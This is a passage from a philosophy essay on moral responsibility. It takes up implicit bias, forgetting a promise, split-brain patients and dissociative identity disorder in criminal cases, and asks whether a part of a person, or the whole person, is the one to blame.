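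In another of Taylor's examples, Martha goes on filling in a questionnaire while a researcher in the next room cries out that she has hurt her ankle. In the original experiment, almost 70 per cent of people who were alone offered to help, but only 7 per cent of those sitting beside someone who did nothing. Taylor's other cases include one based on the rudeness experiment described earlier and one about a woman who gives up on a puzzle after resisting biscuits. Both rest on the kind of research that has proved hard to repeat. But Taylor needs only one convincing case, and he says even an imaginary one would show that accepting an action doesn't guarantee that it is one's own.

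It is much harder to show that a particular person is like Samantha. Suppose that the seminarians' results hold generally and that being in a hurry never makes anyone stop. Then of every 100 people in a hurry, 90 walk past, and 37 of those would have walked past even if they weren't in a hurry. The other 53 walk past because they are in a hurry, but nothing in their behaviour distinguishes them from the 37.

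The more serious difficulty is that the excuse depends on how the person would feel about the causes. Taylor grants that some people would still accept the action if they knew everything, and that for them the causes are not subverting. So if Samantha and a colleague both walk past the man in the doorway because they are late, and the colleague would merely shrug on learning why, then on Taylor's view he is responsible and she is not. Taylor could say the shrug shows how little the colleague cares about the man, which seems a good reason to blame him more than Samantha. But she saw the man and chose to keep walking, so her horror is more like remorse for something she did than evidence that she didn't do it. Levy, who requires only that she know what makes her action wrong, would still hold her responsible.

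### Is the real self what we blame?

Wolf calls theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's "real self" views, and some descriptions of them suggest that we should blame a part of the person. Faraci and Shoemaker, explaining the appeal of these views, write that to blame me is to find fault with me, and that it is hard to see how this could be directed at anything but my real self. Taken literally, this means that the real self, without the person's cravings and habits, bears the responsibility, which would be the stronger claim that responsibility itself can be divided.

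These theories don't need to treat a part of the person as the bearer of responsibility. Frankfurt's real self is a set of second-order volitions and Watson's is a set of values, and neither can hear a complaint or apologise. Both philosophers can say that the person is to blame and that her volitions or values are the ground of her responsibility, meaning what makes it fair to blame her. Fischer and Ravizza also locate the ground in a part of the person and keep the person as the bearer. They require that the responsive mechanism be the agent's own, a condition that would make little sense if we blamed the mechanism itself. Taylor's condition is similar, since it depends on what the agent would accept.

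Arpaly and Schroeder, Korsgaard, and philosophers who assess the agent's own responsiveness don't give any one part this special role, but their theories still explain a person in terms of her parts. In Korsgaard's theory, reason and passion have different functions, and Arpaly and Schroeder consider how well each belief or desire fits with the others. A holist can accept any of these theories, as well as those that privilege one part, because they all hold the person responsible.

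Frankfurt has a good example of what it would take for one outcome to have two bearers of responsibility. Two people, unaware of each other, flick different switches at the same moment, and either switch alone would have turned on the light. Frankfurt says that each is fully responsible for the light going on. He uses this to argue that if someone deliberately addicted the willing addict, both could be fully responsible for his taking the drug. The willing addict also has two sufficient causes inside him, since his addiction would make him take the drug even if he didn't want the craving to win. But nobody would conclude that he and his craving are both fully responsible. The craving had no reasons to act on, whereas the person who addicted him had reasons not to do it and could have acted on them.

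## Are people responsible for biases they reject and things they forget?

Theories that base responsibility on a person's values work best when someone does wrong on purpose. They have more trouble with unwanted bias and forgetting. A recruiter may sincerely believe in treating people equally and still mark down a black candidate, and a friend may intend to run an errand and forget it. Neither seems to have valued or chosen what happened, so we may be inclined to blame a bias or a faulty memory instead, or to blame nobody.

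### What tests of implicit bias measure

An *implicit bias* is an automatic association between a social group and something negative, which can affect what a person does even if she rejects it. Psychologists look for such associations with tests that don't ask people for their opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words or pictures to the left or right as fast as they can. In some rounds, male names go on the same side as career words, and female names on the same side as family words. In other rounds, the pairings switch. Most people are faster and make fewer mistakes when the pairings fit the stereotype, and their score measures the difference. Another version pairs black and white faces with good and bad words. In a review of more than 700,000 people, over 70 per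 cent of white participants found it easier to put black faces with bad words and white faces with good ones.

Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) don't come from a single mental process. Older people tend to show more racial bias on the test than younger people, either because they have stronger preferences or because they are worse at overriding an automatic response. Scores on the IAT and similar measures also correlate only weakly with what people say about their own attitudes, at about 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some psychologists infer that people have two separate attitudes towards the same group, while others think much of the gap is measurement error. In a recent collaboration, researchers with opposing views treated implicit and explicit attitudes as distinct and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between them. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association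 Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critic's blog post, argues that this estimate depends heavily on the assumptions built into their model.

A single IAT score is poor evidence about a particular person. Even two psychologists who have worked for Project Implicit, which runs the test online, say nobody should use it to decide whom to hire, according to Replication Index. Evidence about real decisions comes from other experiments. Holroyd's *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* cites studies in which people rated the same CV lower when it had a woman's name on it. These studies show that some evaluators treated women worse, but they don't identify which evaluators did.

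### Are these biases unconscious?

Implicit bias tests can detect a bias whether or not the person knows about it. Gawronski (2019) points out that researchers have often inferred from this that people don't know about their biases, which doesn't follow.

Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, ask whether people are unaware of their attitudes, of what caused them, or of how they affect behavior, and conclude that strong evidence for any of these is "surprisingly scarce". Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 studies in which people predicted their scores on IATs about five pairs of social groups. The predictions were fairly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.56 after correction for measurement error. They were more accurate in the laboratory (0.61)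 than online (0.37).

People might make these predictions without any special access to their own minds. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, note that participants already know a lot about groups like these and could infer their likely scores from that. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* describes eight experiments, with 6,794 participants, that tried to remove one obvious clue by pushing people's implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions before asking for predictions. On average, the predictions followed the explicit attitudes. Predictions were also much less closely related to implicit attitudes among participants whose two attitudes conflicted (a coefficient of 0.11) than among those whose attitudes agreed (0.38). The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people mostly infer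 them.

Inference may be enough for blame. A driver can't feel that she is slightly over the legal alcohol limit, but she can count her drinks. The experiments give less reason to think that people who reject their own biases can infer them, because these people's two attitudes conflict. But a recruiter who grew up with a stereotype has more evidence to draw on than someone whose attitude an experimenter has just created. She could suspect that she is biased, though she probably couldn't tell whether the bias had affected her judgement of a particular CV.

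### Levy on patchy attitudes

Levy, who thinks responsibility requires consciousness, also has an argument about bias that doesn't rely on that view. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, on The Brains Blog, he accepts that people can control things without being aware of it. A very witty person may be surprised by her own joke and still deserve credit for it, because the joke responds to the mood and content of the conversation. On this account, control is a regular pattern of sensitivity to reasons.

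Levy calls implicit attitudes *patchy endorsements* because he thinks they behave like beliefs in some ways but don't respond to broad classes of reasons. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which people formed equivalent implicit attitudes from a piece of information and from its negation. So someone might have the same automatic response to Tom after hearing that he isn't lazy as after hearing that he is.

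Levy's main case is a man who appoints another man over a better qualified woman because of an implicit bias. Levy says he would be responsible for the choice being sexist only if he were sensitive to the considerations that make it sexist. But the choice is sexist because he is insensitive to them, so he lacks the control that responsibility requires. This conclusion covers only the sexism of the choice, and he could still be responsible for making a hasty appointment.

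An openly sexist recruiter's choice is also sexist because he disregards a woman's better qualifications, but nobody would excuse him. Levy could answer that the open sexist is able to take her qualifications into account and refuses to. The biased man's excuse would then have to be that he was unable to, and it is less clear whether he was unable. In one study Holroyd mentions, people favoured white applicants in their hiring recommendations when both candidates had equally moderate qualifications that didn't settle the matter. Someone who behaves this way may respond perfectly well to an outstanding CV.

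The dispute over whether to assess a mechanism or an agent matters here because the bias may respond to reasons only patchily, while the man who has it responds to them fairly well. Levy can fairly reply that noticing a large difference between candidates doesn't show that the man could have noticed a small one, and the small one was what mattered. Perhaps he couldn't have noticed it by reading the files in the usual way, but he could have read them differently, for example with the names removed.

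### Could the recruiter have done better?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks we shouldn't blame people for biases that they are completely unaware of and that come solely from living in a sexist culture. Holroyd replies that culture isn't the only influence. People who think it important in itself to behave without prejudice tend to show less bias on tests of implicit bias than people who care mainly about what others will think. Psychologists have suggested that their values set up automatic processes that weaken biased associations or hold them back. If so, how much bias someone shows depends partly on what she cares about, even if she never consciously suppresses it.

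This suggests that the bias is not simply separate from the rest of the recruiter's mind. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and it is least helpful about people who care a great deal about equality and show bias anyway. Their values may already have reduced the bias as much as they can. Holroyd also distinguishes between having a bias, acting under its influence and failing to respond after learning about it. Saul agrees that people can be to blame for failing to respond. The disagreement is mainly about whether they can be to blame for acting on a bias before they learn about it.

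In *Who's Responsible for This?*, Washington and Kelly think people can be responsible for biases they don't know they have, because excuses have exceptions. In their example, Cate has an excuse if she eats her roommate's cookies while sleepwalking, but not if she took a pill that she knows makes her sleepwalk and binge. Likewise, ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is responsible for being ignorant. On their view, someone unaware of her bias can be to blame for acting on it if knowledge about such biases is available around her and her role makes it relevant.

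Suppose two recruiters have the same bias and wrongly reject equally good candidates, one in 1985 and one today. On a holist view, today's recruiter may be to blame while the earlier one is not, because advice about bias is now easy to find and her job gives her a reason to look for it. Anyone who blames the bias itself would have to blame it equally in both cases. Someone who blames only the conscious system cannot blame today's recruiter if she never thought about bias, because no conscious process did anything wrong. Even then, a holist can say that she should have found out.

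She needs no theory of implicit attitudes to know that a name can affect how people read a CV. An opponent might object that the science is too unsettled for her to have learned anything from it, but that is a poor excuse for leaving names on applications. It would be a good excuse for not knowing what an IAT score means.

Buckwalter (2018), in *Implicit attitudes and the ability argument*, criticises the reasoning that would excuse her:

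1. She can't control her implicit attitude.
2. The attitude causes her action.
3. She is responsible for the action only if she can control it.
4. So she isn't responsible for the action.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can often control an action without being able to control its cause. Someone with hay fever can't help needing to sneeze, but he can turn away from food. Buckwalter also doubts each premise. A meta-analysis covering more than 80,000 participants found that various procedures can change implicit attitudes. In one experiment, participants who silently thought the word "safe" whenever they saw a black face were less influenced by stereotypes when sorting pictures of weapons. The changes were small, though, and later work suggests they may not last.

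Buckwalter is right about the logic, but the ability argument needs only a small repair. Its defender could add the premise that a recruiter who can't tell when her bias is at work may be unable to correct its effects as they happen. People usually feel a sneeze coming, whereas a biased judgement of a CV feels like any other judgement. The recruiter would still have the ecological control that Judie had, because she can remove names or set her criteria before she reads any CVs, even if she never notices the bias. Levy accepts that people can be indirectly responsible in this way.

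In *Are you responsible for your unconscious self?*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Maoz and Mudrik say we should hold people responsible for decisions that unconscious influences have affected. Their example is a doctor who prescribes less medicine to black patients than to white ones. They also want to train people to recognise how such influences work. This fits holism well, since the doctor herself gets the training and answers to the patients. But training someone doesn't imply that she has done wrong, and a hospital could train all its doctors without blaming any of them. Whether this doctor is to blame depends on what she could have known and done, and she might have learned a good deal from her patients' records.

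### The forgotten bourbon

In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas describe a case in which Randy is about to leave home for the office when Al calls to say that they are out of bourbon. Randy's usual route goes past a liquor store, so he promises to buy some. On the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing on omissions, and he is still thinking about it when he arrives without the bourbon.

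Al will blame Randy, and it seems appropriate for Randy to apologise. Yet Randy never decided to break his promise, and he wanted to keep it. It's also not obvious that we can trace his responsibility to an earlier wrong, because he did nothing wrong before he set out. In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray considers a similar case, in which a man forgets to buy milk and his partner tells him he should have known. Murray thinks this reply merely explains one failure by another, unless we can say what in the man fell short.

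For Murray and Vargas, the relevant capacity is *vigilance*, which lets people become aware of considerations that matter for what they should do. Nobody can keep every plan in mind, so the brain stores some plans and links them to cues. When the right cue appears, a control system has to interrupt the current activity. If Randy had remembered the bourbon, seeing the store would have set off a conflict between walking on and going in, and the system would have favoured going in. Randy has this capacity, and because of his promise, Al could reasonably expect him to use it.

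They compare Randy with Faye, who is broke and walks past a store without knowing that its millionth customer will win a large cash prize. She would have won it if she had gone in. Faye isn't to blame, because she never had the information and had no way to get it, whereas Randy had it and forgot it.

How much vigilance people owe depends on the situation. Murray says driving requires little vigilance on a dry, straight, empty highway in Wyoming and much more on a narrow city street at rush hour. The distracted driver passed a junction where cyclists cross, so she fell short of a fairly high standard, even if her attention would have been good enough in Wyoming.

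On Murray and Vargas's view, it makes no sense to ask what Randy himself does to control his control system, because the system's working is part of what it is for him to be in control. This avoids positing a second agent inside Randy who runs the system, and it is a clear example of how a person can be analysed into subsystems without dividing the blame among them.

They have more difficulty with luck. They excuse Faye partly because winning would have been a matter of luck, but whether a cue reminds Randy may also be luck. They admit this and say that most theories of control face the same problem. Reliability may provide a better answer. If Randy remembers 19 errands out of 20, chance may determine which one he forgets, but it doesn't explain why he usually remembers. Faye has no ability to detect prizes, so no such ability could have failed on this occasion.

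### One model of attention, two verdicts

On the model of attention described earlier, the driver missed the light because her argument with her colleague had a higher score than the junction. Sub-personal processes assign these scores, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a *priority map*. The encyclopedia uses the model to describe what may have happened to Randy. Most of the research is about visual attention, but many researchers think attention to thoughts works similarly.

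Suppose that when Randy leaves home, thinking about omissions scores 6 and thinking about bourbon scores 2. It makes sense for him to think about omissions then, since he can't buy bourbon yet. As he reaches the store, the score for bourbon should rise to 9, because he can now buy it. If the processes that update the map don't respond to the store and leave the score at 2, he keeps thinking about omissions and walks past.

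The model can support blaming Randy for forgetting. The processes behind the scores learn from experience and usually follow a person's aims, so they respond to reasons with the flexibility that many philosophers think control requires. Randy therefore controlled his attention and is responsible for forgetting, which is broadly Murray and Vargas's position.

It can also support an excuse. If omissions outscored bourbon at the store although Randy cared more about keeping his promise just then, his map was inaccurate by his own standards. He chose what to attend to on the basis of false information, and ignorance can excuse people who aren't at fault for it. On this reading, if he never cared much about the promise, the map may have been accurate, and he doesn't have this excuse.

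The second reading gives a strange result when the stakes are high. Murray and Vargas mention caretakers who forget that a child is in the back seat of the car. Almost nothing matters more to a loving parent than her child, so if she forgets, her map must have been wildly inaccurate, and she would seem to have a much better excuse than Randy. Her love is a good reason to pity her and not to think her callous, but it also helps to explain why we expected so much vigilance from her. A person has a better excuse when her map goes wrong despite every reasonable precaution than when it merely fails to reflect her values.

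The model doesn't support blaming a part of Randy. The processes that failed to raise the score never promised Al anything and couldn't understand his complaint. If only the conscious system can be responsible, then either nobody is to blame for the missing bourbon or the conscious system is to blame for thinking about omissions, even though there was nothing wrong with that. Al's complaint is that Randy himself didn't do what he said he would.

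### Blame, correction or training

In seven experiments with 6,181 people, reported in *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) found that pleading forgetfulness usually increased blame. Participants thought that the lapse could and should have been prevented. They were more lenient if the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. These are only people's judgements, but they fit the idea that responsibility depends on whether the person could have done better.

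Setman thinks blame works as training, and Bjornsson (2022) similarly proposes that seeing something as a person's fault serves to direct negative attention to where their responsiveness fell short. If blame does work as training, it should work better on Randy than on the recruiter, because Randy discovers his mistake within the hour, Al is annoyed, and next time Randy may set a reminder on his phone.

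The recruiter gets no such signal. The candidate never learns why she rejected him, and she doesn't know which of her decisions were biased. General disapproval might even make things worse. In an experiment that Buckwalter describes, participants who read that discrimination is socially unacceptable showed more implicit bias than those who read nothing of the kind, while those who read that they could freely choose to be unprejudiced showed less. The experiment used priming, so it is weak evidence, like the rudeness experiment above. Holroyd thinks it could be constructive for people to believe they can be to blame for their biases.

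Blaming the recruiter may therefore be fair but teach her very little. Removing names from applications would protect candidates straight away, whether or not she deserves blame. If her employer also wants her to learn, someone will have to check her past decisions and show her what they find.

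## Can one human body hold more than one responsible agent?

A recruiter's bias can't understand a rejected candidate's complaint, so there is good reason not to blame the bias. But some parts of people may be able to understand more. Surgery that separates the two halves of the brain seems to leave each half with its own perceptions and intentions. Someone with multiple personalities may commit a crime in one of them and know nothing about it in another. If a hemisphere or a personality can grasp reasons, the homunculus objection is no longer a reason not to blame it.

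### Cutting the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Long before surgeons first cut it, philosophers and scientists argued about what would happen. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that in 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted two selves, just as cutting a worm in half produces two worms. William McDougall, who thought the mind was immaterial, expected his consciousness to stay whole, and asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he became incurably ill. Wigan had argued in 1844 that everyone already has two minds, partly because some people lose almost an entire hemisphere and still manage reasonably well.

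Surgeons eventually cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. Seizures most often start in one hemisphere and can spread to the other, so cutting the connection might at least let a patient stay conscious. The surgeon van Wagenen carried out the first operations around 1940. The neurologist Akelaitis examined the patients and found almost no change in their behaviour. In 1949 a neurophysiologist joked that the only demonstrable function of the corpus callosum was to spread seizures. Schechter thinks that van Wagenen probably didn't cut all the way through, and that the usual neurological tests couldn't have revealed the main effects anyway. Better tests came after 1962, when the surgeon Vogel operated on Bill Jenkins, the first of the modern patients.

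The newer tests send information to one hemisphere at a time, and Schechter describes them in a blog post with the same title as the book. A patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen, and the experimenter flashes the word KEY to the left of it and RING to the right. KEY reaches mainly the right hemisphere, which mostly controls the left hand, and RING reaches mainly the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and speech.

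When the experimenter asks what he saw, the patient says "ring" and denies seeing anything on the left. Then he looks at some pictures and points to what he saw named on the screen, picking a ring with his right hand and a key with his left. He doesn't pick the picture of a keyring with either hand. If the experimenter asked whether the words on the two sides were the same, he would have to guess.

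Schechter argues that there are two thinkers here, as if one person saw RING but not KEY and another saw KEY but not RING. Schechter compares this to emailing a company's customer service department. If each reply shows an understanding of your latest message but never of how your messages fit together, you are probably writing to several people.

Bennett and Hacker, who object to ascribing sight to parts of the brain, could say that one patient saw both words and can report each of them in only one way. That would explain why his hands disagree, but not why he misses the keyring, since someone who had seen both words would normally be able to put them together. So the results are good evidence that something has divided, even if only the patient's ability to combine what he sees.

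The division is incomplete because the surgery leaves structures below the cortex connected. Schechter devotes a chapter to the objection that these structures keep the mind whole, including evidence that patients keep some unity in their emotions, attention, peripheral vision and control of movement. The two hemispheres can also influence each other through the patient's behaviour. After his left hand has pointed to the key, the patient can look at the picture, say "key" and infer that this was the other word. Schechter thinks this influence is strangely indirect, since you could also work out what another person had seen by watching where she points.

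Shared emotion seems less like watching a stranger. The separated hemispheres are more like two rooms in Simon's building example, described earlier, than the recruiter's conscious and automatic processes were, but the wall between them has gaps. Schechter's claim that there are two minds doesn't require the minds to be completely separate.

### Two minds, one "I"

Schechter nevertheless thinks that a split-brain patient is one person, partly because of how patients talk. In a second post about the book, Schechter explains that a patient says "I" about whatever either hand does. She might say "Why did I do that?" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but she never says "She did it" or suggests asking the right hemisphere. On Schechter's view, the thinker who depends on the left hemisphere does all or nearly all of the talking, and she claims as her own the actions that the other thinker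 began.

An opponent could take this as evidence that there was only ever one thinker, since two would notice each other, but Schechter doubts that they would. Neither could observe the other's thoughts or intentions, so each would notice only that she sometimes did things she hadn't meant to do. People who give up a drug and go back to it within hours have the same experience, and they wonder what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else shares their body. The patients had also lived through years of uncontrollable seizures and knew that surgeons had operated on their brains, so they had another way to explain such actions.

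People ordinarily use their bodies to tell themselves apart from others. You can feel the position of your own legs without looking, and you can move them just by intending to. Both of the patient's thinkers feel and move the same body, so neither can tell herself from the other in this way. Schechter calls the missing ability the *capacity for self-distinction*. Each thinker can tell the patient as a whole from everybody else, but she can tell herself from the other thinker only by theorising.

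Schechter argues that persons must be able to recognize one another as separate thinkers, because this ability makes possible the kind of life that persons share. Being embarrassed in front of someone, for example, requires thinking of her as another thinker who is judging you. A split-brain patient's two thinkers can't be embarrassed in front of each other. They can relate to each other, and to everyone else, only as parts of one person, and Schechter concludes that together they are one person.

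Schechter says that if split-brain patients did start using "she" for what the other hemisphere did, two beings would seem to be speaking out of one mouth. Van Wagenen reported that one of his patients referred to herself in the third person after surgery. That isn't much evidence against Schechter, since the episode was short and van Wagenen may not have cut her corpus callosum completely.

A more serious problem is that two people can fail to recognise each other and still be two people. Suppose two clerks work alternate shifts at one desk, and each believes that nobody else uses it. When one finds a letter she doesn't remember writing, she puts it down to bad memory. If the other embezzles money, the first isn't to blame, even if she sincerely says "I must have done it."

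Schechter can answer that the clerks would tell each other apart as soon as they met, whereas the patient's thinkers never could. But a patient might learn about the other thinker from a book. Luke Roelofs, commenting on the second post, imagines such a patient trying to detect her body-mate's influence on her other hand, and then wondering which of the two she is. Schechter's argument requires that such knowledge would not be enough to make them two persons. That is plausible for embarrassment, which depends on another person's presence, but less so for blame, because we can blame people we have never met and know about only by inference.

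### Who answers for the left hand?

In one kind of behaviour, Akelaitis noticed an "apparent conflict" between what a patient wanted to do and what the patient did. Suppose a split-brain patient is chatting pleasantly with a neighbour when his left hand shoves her. He is astonished and apologises.

If Schechter is right that the man is one person, he is the right one to apologize, since he did the shoving. Unlike a muscle spasm, the shove may have come from an intention supported by his right hemisphere. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question, which depends on what grounds responsibility. If most of what he knew and cared about had no chance to influence the shove, Levy's account of integration would probably excuse him. Someone who thinks a narrower kind of control is enough for responsibility might still blame him, but less. If this has happened before, he might also be to blame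 for standing so close to her.

One could instead try to blame the thinker that depends on the right hemisphere. In the earlier driving case, the cyclist would get only one explanation, which counted against blaming the driver's conscious system. But a split-brain patient might give two different answers. An experimenter could flash "Why did you push her?" to the left of the fixation point and offer the left hand cards with possible answers. The left hand might point to "I was angry" while the patient says aloud that he has no idea. That would be some evidence of a second party who could answer for the shove.

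Choosing a card falls well short of taking part in a conversation about it. Schechter says that in some patients the right hemisphere seems to have acquired a little speech, but never whole sentences. But a hemisphere that can't speak may still understand. If the right-hemisphere thinker understood that shoving hurts and could have held back, it would meet much of what blame requires, whether or not it counts as a person. Outside the laboratory, nobody could direct a complaint to it alone, because the patient would hear the complaint with both hemispheres.

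### A disputed diagnosis

Split-brain patients have had a well-documented operation, but psychiatrists disagree about whether multiple personality, now called *dissociative identity disorder*, is a real condition. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder* (2001), give the criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual. The patient has two or more distinct identities, at least two of which repeatedly take control of her behaviour, and she can't recall important personal information that people don't ordinarily forget. These symptoms must not be the result of drugs or a medical condition such as epilepsy. The dominant identity is usually called the *host* and the others *alters*, though some writers call all of them alters.

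Some experts doubt that dissociative identity disorder exists. *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID* (Matthews, 2003) reports that American cases had risen sharply. Doctors may have been getting better at recognising the disorder, or they may have been suggesting it to their patients. *Dissociative identity disorder*, an article for clinicians, describes a case in which a West Virginia court refused to accept the diagnosis as evidence because it was too speculative.

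This dispute affects blame less than one might expect. A defendant who pretends to have an alter is lying, while one who sincerely believes in an alter because a therapist suggested it is mistaken about herself. Matthews describes genuine patients in a similar way, as single people whose disorder breaks up their personalities and leaves them mistaken about who they are. For both the mistaken defendant and the genuine patient, blame depends on how much the condition affects what she can recognise and control.

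### Which personality is on trial?

American courts have given different answers. Doctors had diagnosed Robin Grimsley with multiple personality disorder in 1977, and she had been in psychotherapy for five years. When she received a report of a lump in her breast, an alternate personality emerged named Jennifer, who was impulsive, angry and a heavy drinker. Police charged Grimsley with drunk driving. She argued in her defence that when Jennifer was in control, Robin didn't know what was happening and couldn't do anything about it.

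In 1982 an Ohio court held a driver with multiple personalities responsible. The judges wrote that "there was only one person driving the car" and that her state of consciousness didn't matter, as long as the personality in control was conscious and acting voluntarily.

The defendant in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* disguised herself as a medical student, took a newborn baby from a hospital nursery and carried it to another state. She told a former boyfriend that she had just given birth to his child, and had taken blood and a placenta from the hospital to convince him. She spent several weeks with her family and then headed home. When the police stopped her, she tried to hide the baby. Her defence was that her host personality had been unaware of the kidnapping for all or part of this time.

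The jury convicted her. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the trial court was wrong to consider only the alters who knew about the crime. The appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the host had not been in control and, because of a severe mental disorder, could not appreciate that the conduct was wrong. It sent the case back for further proceedings.

Hawaii's Supreme Court had set a third test in *State v. Rodrigues* in 1984. It said each personality might or might not be criminally responsible for its own acts, so experts had to examine every one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that the court didn't explain what to do if some were guilty and others innocent.

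The choice of test could decide Grimsley's case. Under the Ohio test she is guilty, because Jennifer knew she was driving. Under the test from *Denny-Shaffer* she may have a defence, because Robin was unaware of it. Under the Hawaiian test, a court would examine both of them, find that they differed, and be unsure how to decide the case.

The article for clinicians lists other rulings. In 1978 a court found that Milligan, who was charged with rape, was not culpable because he lacked an integrated personality. In a murder case two years later, a court held that multiple personalities do not rule out criminal responsibility.

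### Must every alter be guilty?

The law professor Elyn Saks offers a rule for the cases that *Rodrigues* left open. She would acquit a defendant with the disorder unless every alter acquiesced in the crime, either by taking part in it or by not preventing it when it could have. She thinks this rule follows whether alters are separate persons, centres of consciousness enough like persons to deserve the law's protection, or fragments of one deeply divided person.

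According to Matthews, the philosopher Jennifer Radden also believes that these patients contain more than one person. If so, Saks's rule has a strong moral basis. Saks appeals to the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to prison. That principle usually concerns mistaken convictions, but here a court would be imprisoning somebody it knew to be innocent, which is worse.

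Under this rule, though, having more alters can make a defendant less likely to be guilty. Suppose each alter has a 50% chance of having acquiesced, independently of the others. A defendant with two alters would be guilty one time in four, and a defendant with twenty would be guilty about one time in a million. This makes sense if every alter is a person, since there are more innocent people to protect. If the alters are fragments of one person, it is hard to see why the number of fragments should matter so much.

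Saks argues separately that if alters are only fragments, a decision that leaves out large parts of someone may not represent her as a whole, and courts have already excused sleepwalkers and people acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. This resembles Levy's reason for excusing Kenneth Parks. But Parks apparently didn't know that he was stabbing anyone. Denny-Shaffer's plan took account of what a hospital would notice, what her former boyfriend would believe and what the police were looking for, so much more of her mind seems to have been at work. Her dividedness might still reduce her blame, even if her case is unlike his.

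### Are alters separate persons?

Behnke helped Saks write her 1997 book on the subject, *Jekyll on Trial*, but he and Sinnott-Armstrong reject the claim that alters are persons. Saks relies on Daniel Dennett's conditions for being a person, which include being rational, using language, being self-conscious and having moral duties. Some alters seem to meet all of them.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that these conditions distinguish persons from plants and animals but do not distinguish one person from another. They imagine an ordinary man called Norm and use "NormPart" for Norm as he is on a particular day or in a particular mood. NormPart is rational, talks and has a duty not to lie, because all this is true of Norm then. Nobody would conclude that NormPart is a second person. Jennifer could likewise meet Dennett's conditions just because Grimsley meets them while Jennifer is in control.

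Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke argue that other tests, which might count Robin and Jennifer as two persons, fail in ordinary cases. If remaining the same person required keeping the same personality, a heroin addict who changed completely after a religious conversion could not inherit what his grandfather had left him, or be guilty of his earlier crimes. Carol Rovane defines an individual person as a set of thoughts and intentions committed to unifying projects and to overall rational unity. But a married couple can share long-term projects and still be two people. A man with severe manic depression may value nothing in one phase that he valued in the other, but he is still one person.

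The test most relevant to blame is awareness and control. Robin didn't know what Jennifer was doing and couldn't stop her. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer that we can't control what we did yesterday and may have forgotten it, but we still did it. They think alters are related to each other in the same way as a person's earlier and later selves.

This comparison works best when only one alter is conscious at a time. Clinicians sometimes report that one alter is aware of another's thoughts, and such an alter might watch a theft without being able to prevent it. Her position isn't much like that of someone looking back on yesterday. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that an alter who commits a crime can often control herself at the time. But that shows only that someone in the body had control. An opponent could still ask why the watching alter should count as the same person as the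 one who acted.

### One brain and a shared past

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke therefore propose a sufficient condition for being one person. Two alters belong to the same person if they have the same brain and their chains of memory converge, meaning that they lead back to the same experience. In their example, Mel starts day care in 1994 and later develops the disorder. If each of his alters remembers something that happened to him on his first day, they are remembering an experience that one child had. Alters who lack such memories now can still meet the condition if memories linking them to the same experience existed at some point since, or if therapy could bring them back. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think Robin and Jennifer very probably meet it.

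Matthews agrees that these patients are single persons but thinks this argument doesn't show it. In his counterexample, surgeons divide Gaz's brain a year after he starts school and put each half into a different body. Both of the resulting people remember Gaz's first day at school, but they are clearly two people, so convergent memories can't be enough to make someone a single person.

Gaz does not refute the combined condition, because the two people no longer have the same brain. Matthews answers that the shared brain adds nothing to the argument. Everyone in this dispute already accepts that Robin and Jennifer have one brain, which is what makes the case puzzling. Someone who thinks a single brain can support two persons has no reason to accept a condition that rules this out.

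Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke could instead treat shared memories as evidence of identity. Matthews objects that one shared memory is ordinarily good evidence because it is a sign of thousands of other connections, but in this disorder many of those connections are missing. He cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that two stages of a life belong to one person only if, over any day, they have at least half as many psychological connections as nearly everyone has. A dozen childhood memories would fall far short of that threshold.

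Matthews is right about memories of particular experiences, but they aren't the only psychological connections. Jennifer could drive a car and speak English, and presumably she hadn't learned either from scratch. If alters share most of their skills and general knowledge, as well as some childhood memories, the case for one person is much stronger than it looks on the convergence test alone. That would also fit Matthews's own view that there is a single life with serious gaps.

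Finding that there is one person doesn't settle whether she is responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think a court should treat the alters as mental states of the defendant. It should ask the same questions it would ask about anyone else, such as whether she knew what she was doing and could control it, rather than how divided she was. The Ohio court took roughly this approach with Grimsley.

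Matthews, in work with Jeanette Kennett, thinks the disorder damages self-control so badly that the person is not responsible for the crime. But once she knows her condition could be dangerous, she has a responsibility to deal with it, much like a driver who knows he has seizures. Grimsley had known about her condition for years, so if Jennifer had drunk and driven before, Grimsley had a reason to arrange for someone else to keep her car keys. If bad news had never set off a similar episode, it is harder to blame her for being unprepared.

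Matthews and Kennett's claim is probably too general to fit every defendant. Denny-Shaffer tried to hide the baby, which suggests that she was still responding to some reasons, as the schoolteacher with the tumour was when he hid his behaviour. How much self-control she had depends on facts about her during that month.

### Punishing one agent in a shared body

Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke see a practical reason for the law to regard all the alters in one body as one person, because a prison can't hold Jennifer without also holding Robin, who shares her body. They raise this point in answering philosophers who doubt that personal identity is a coherent idea. If the idea isn't coherent, they argue, nobody can use it to object to the punishment, and the law may as well group mental states in whatever way is most workable.

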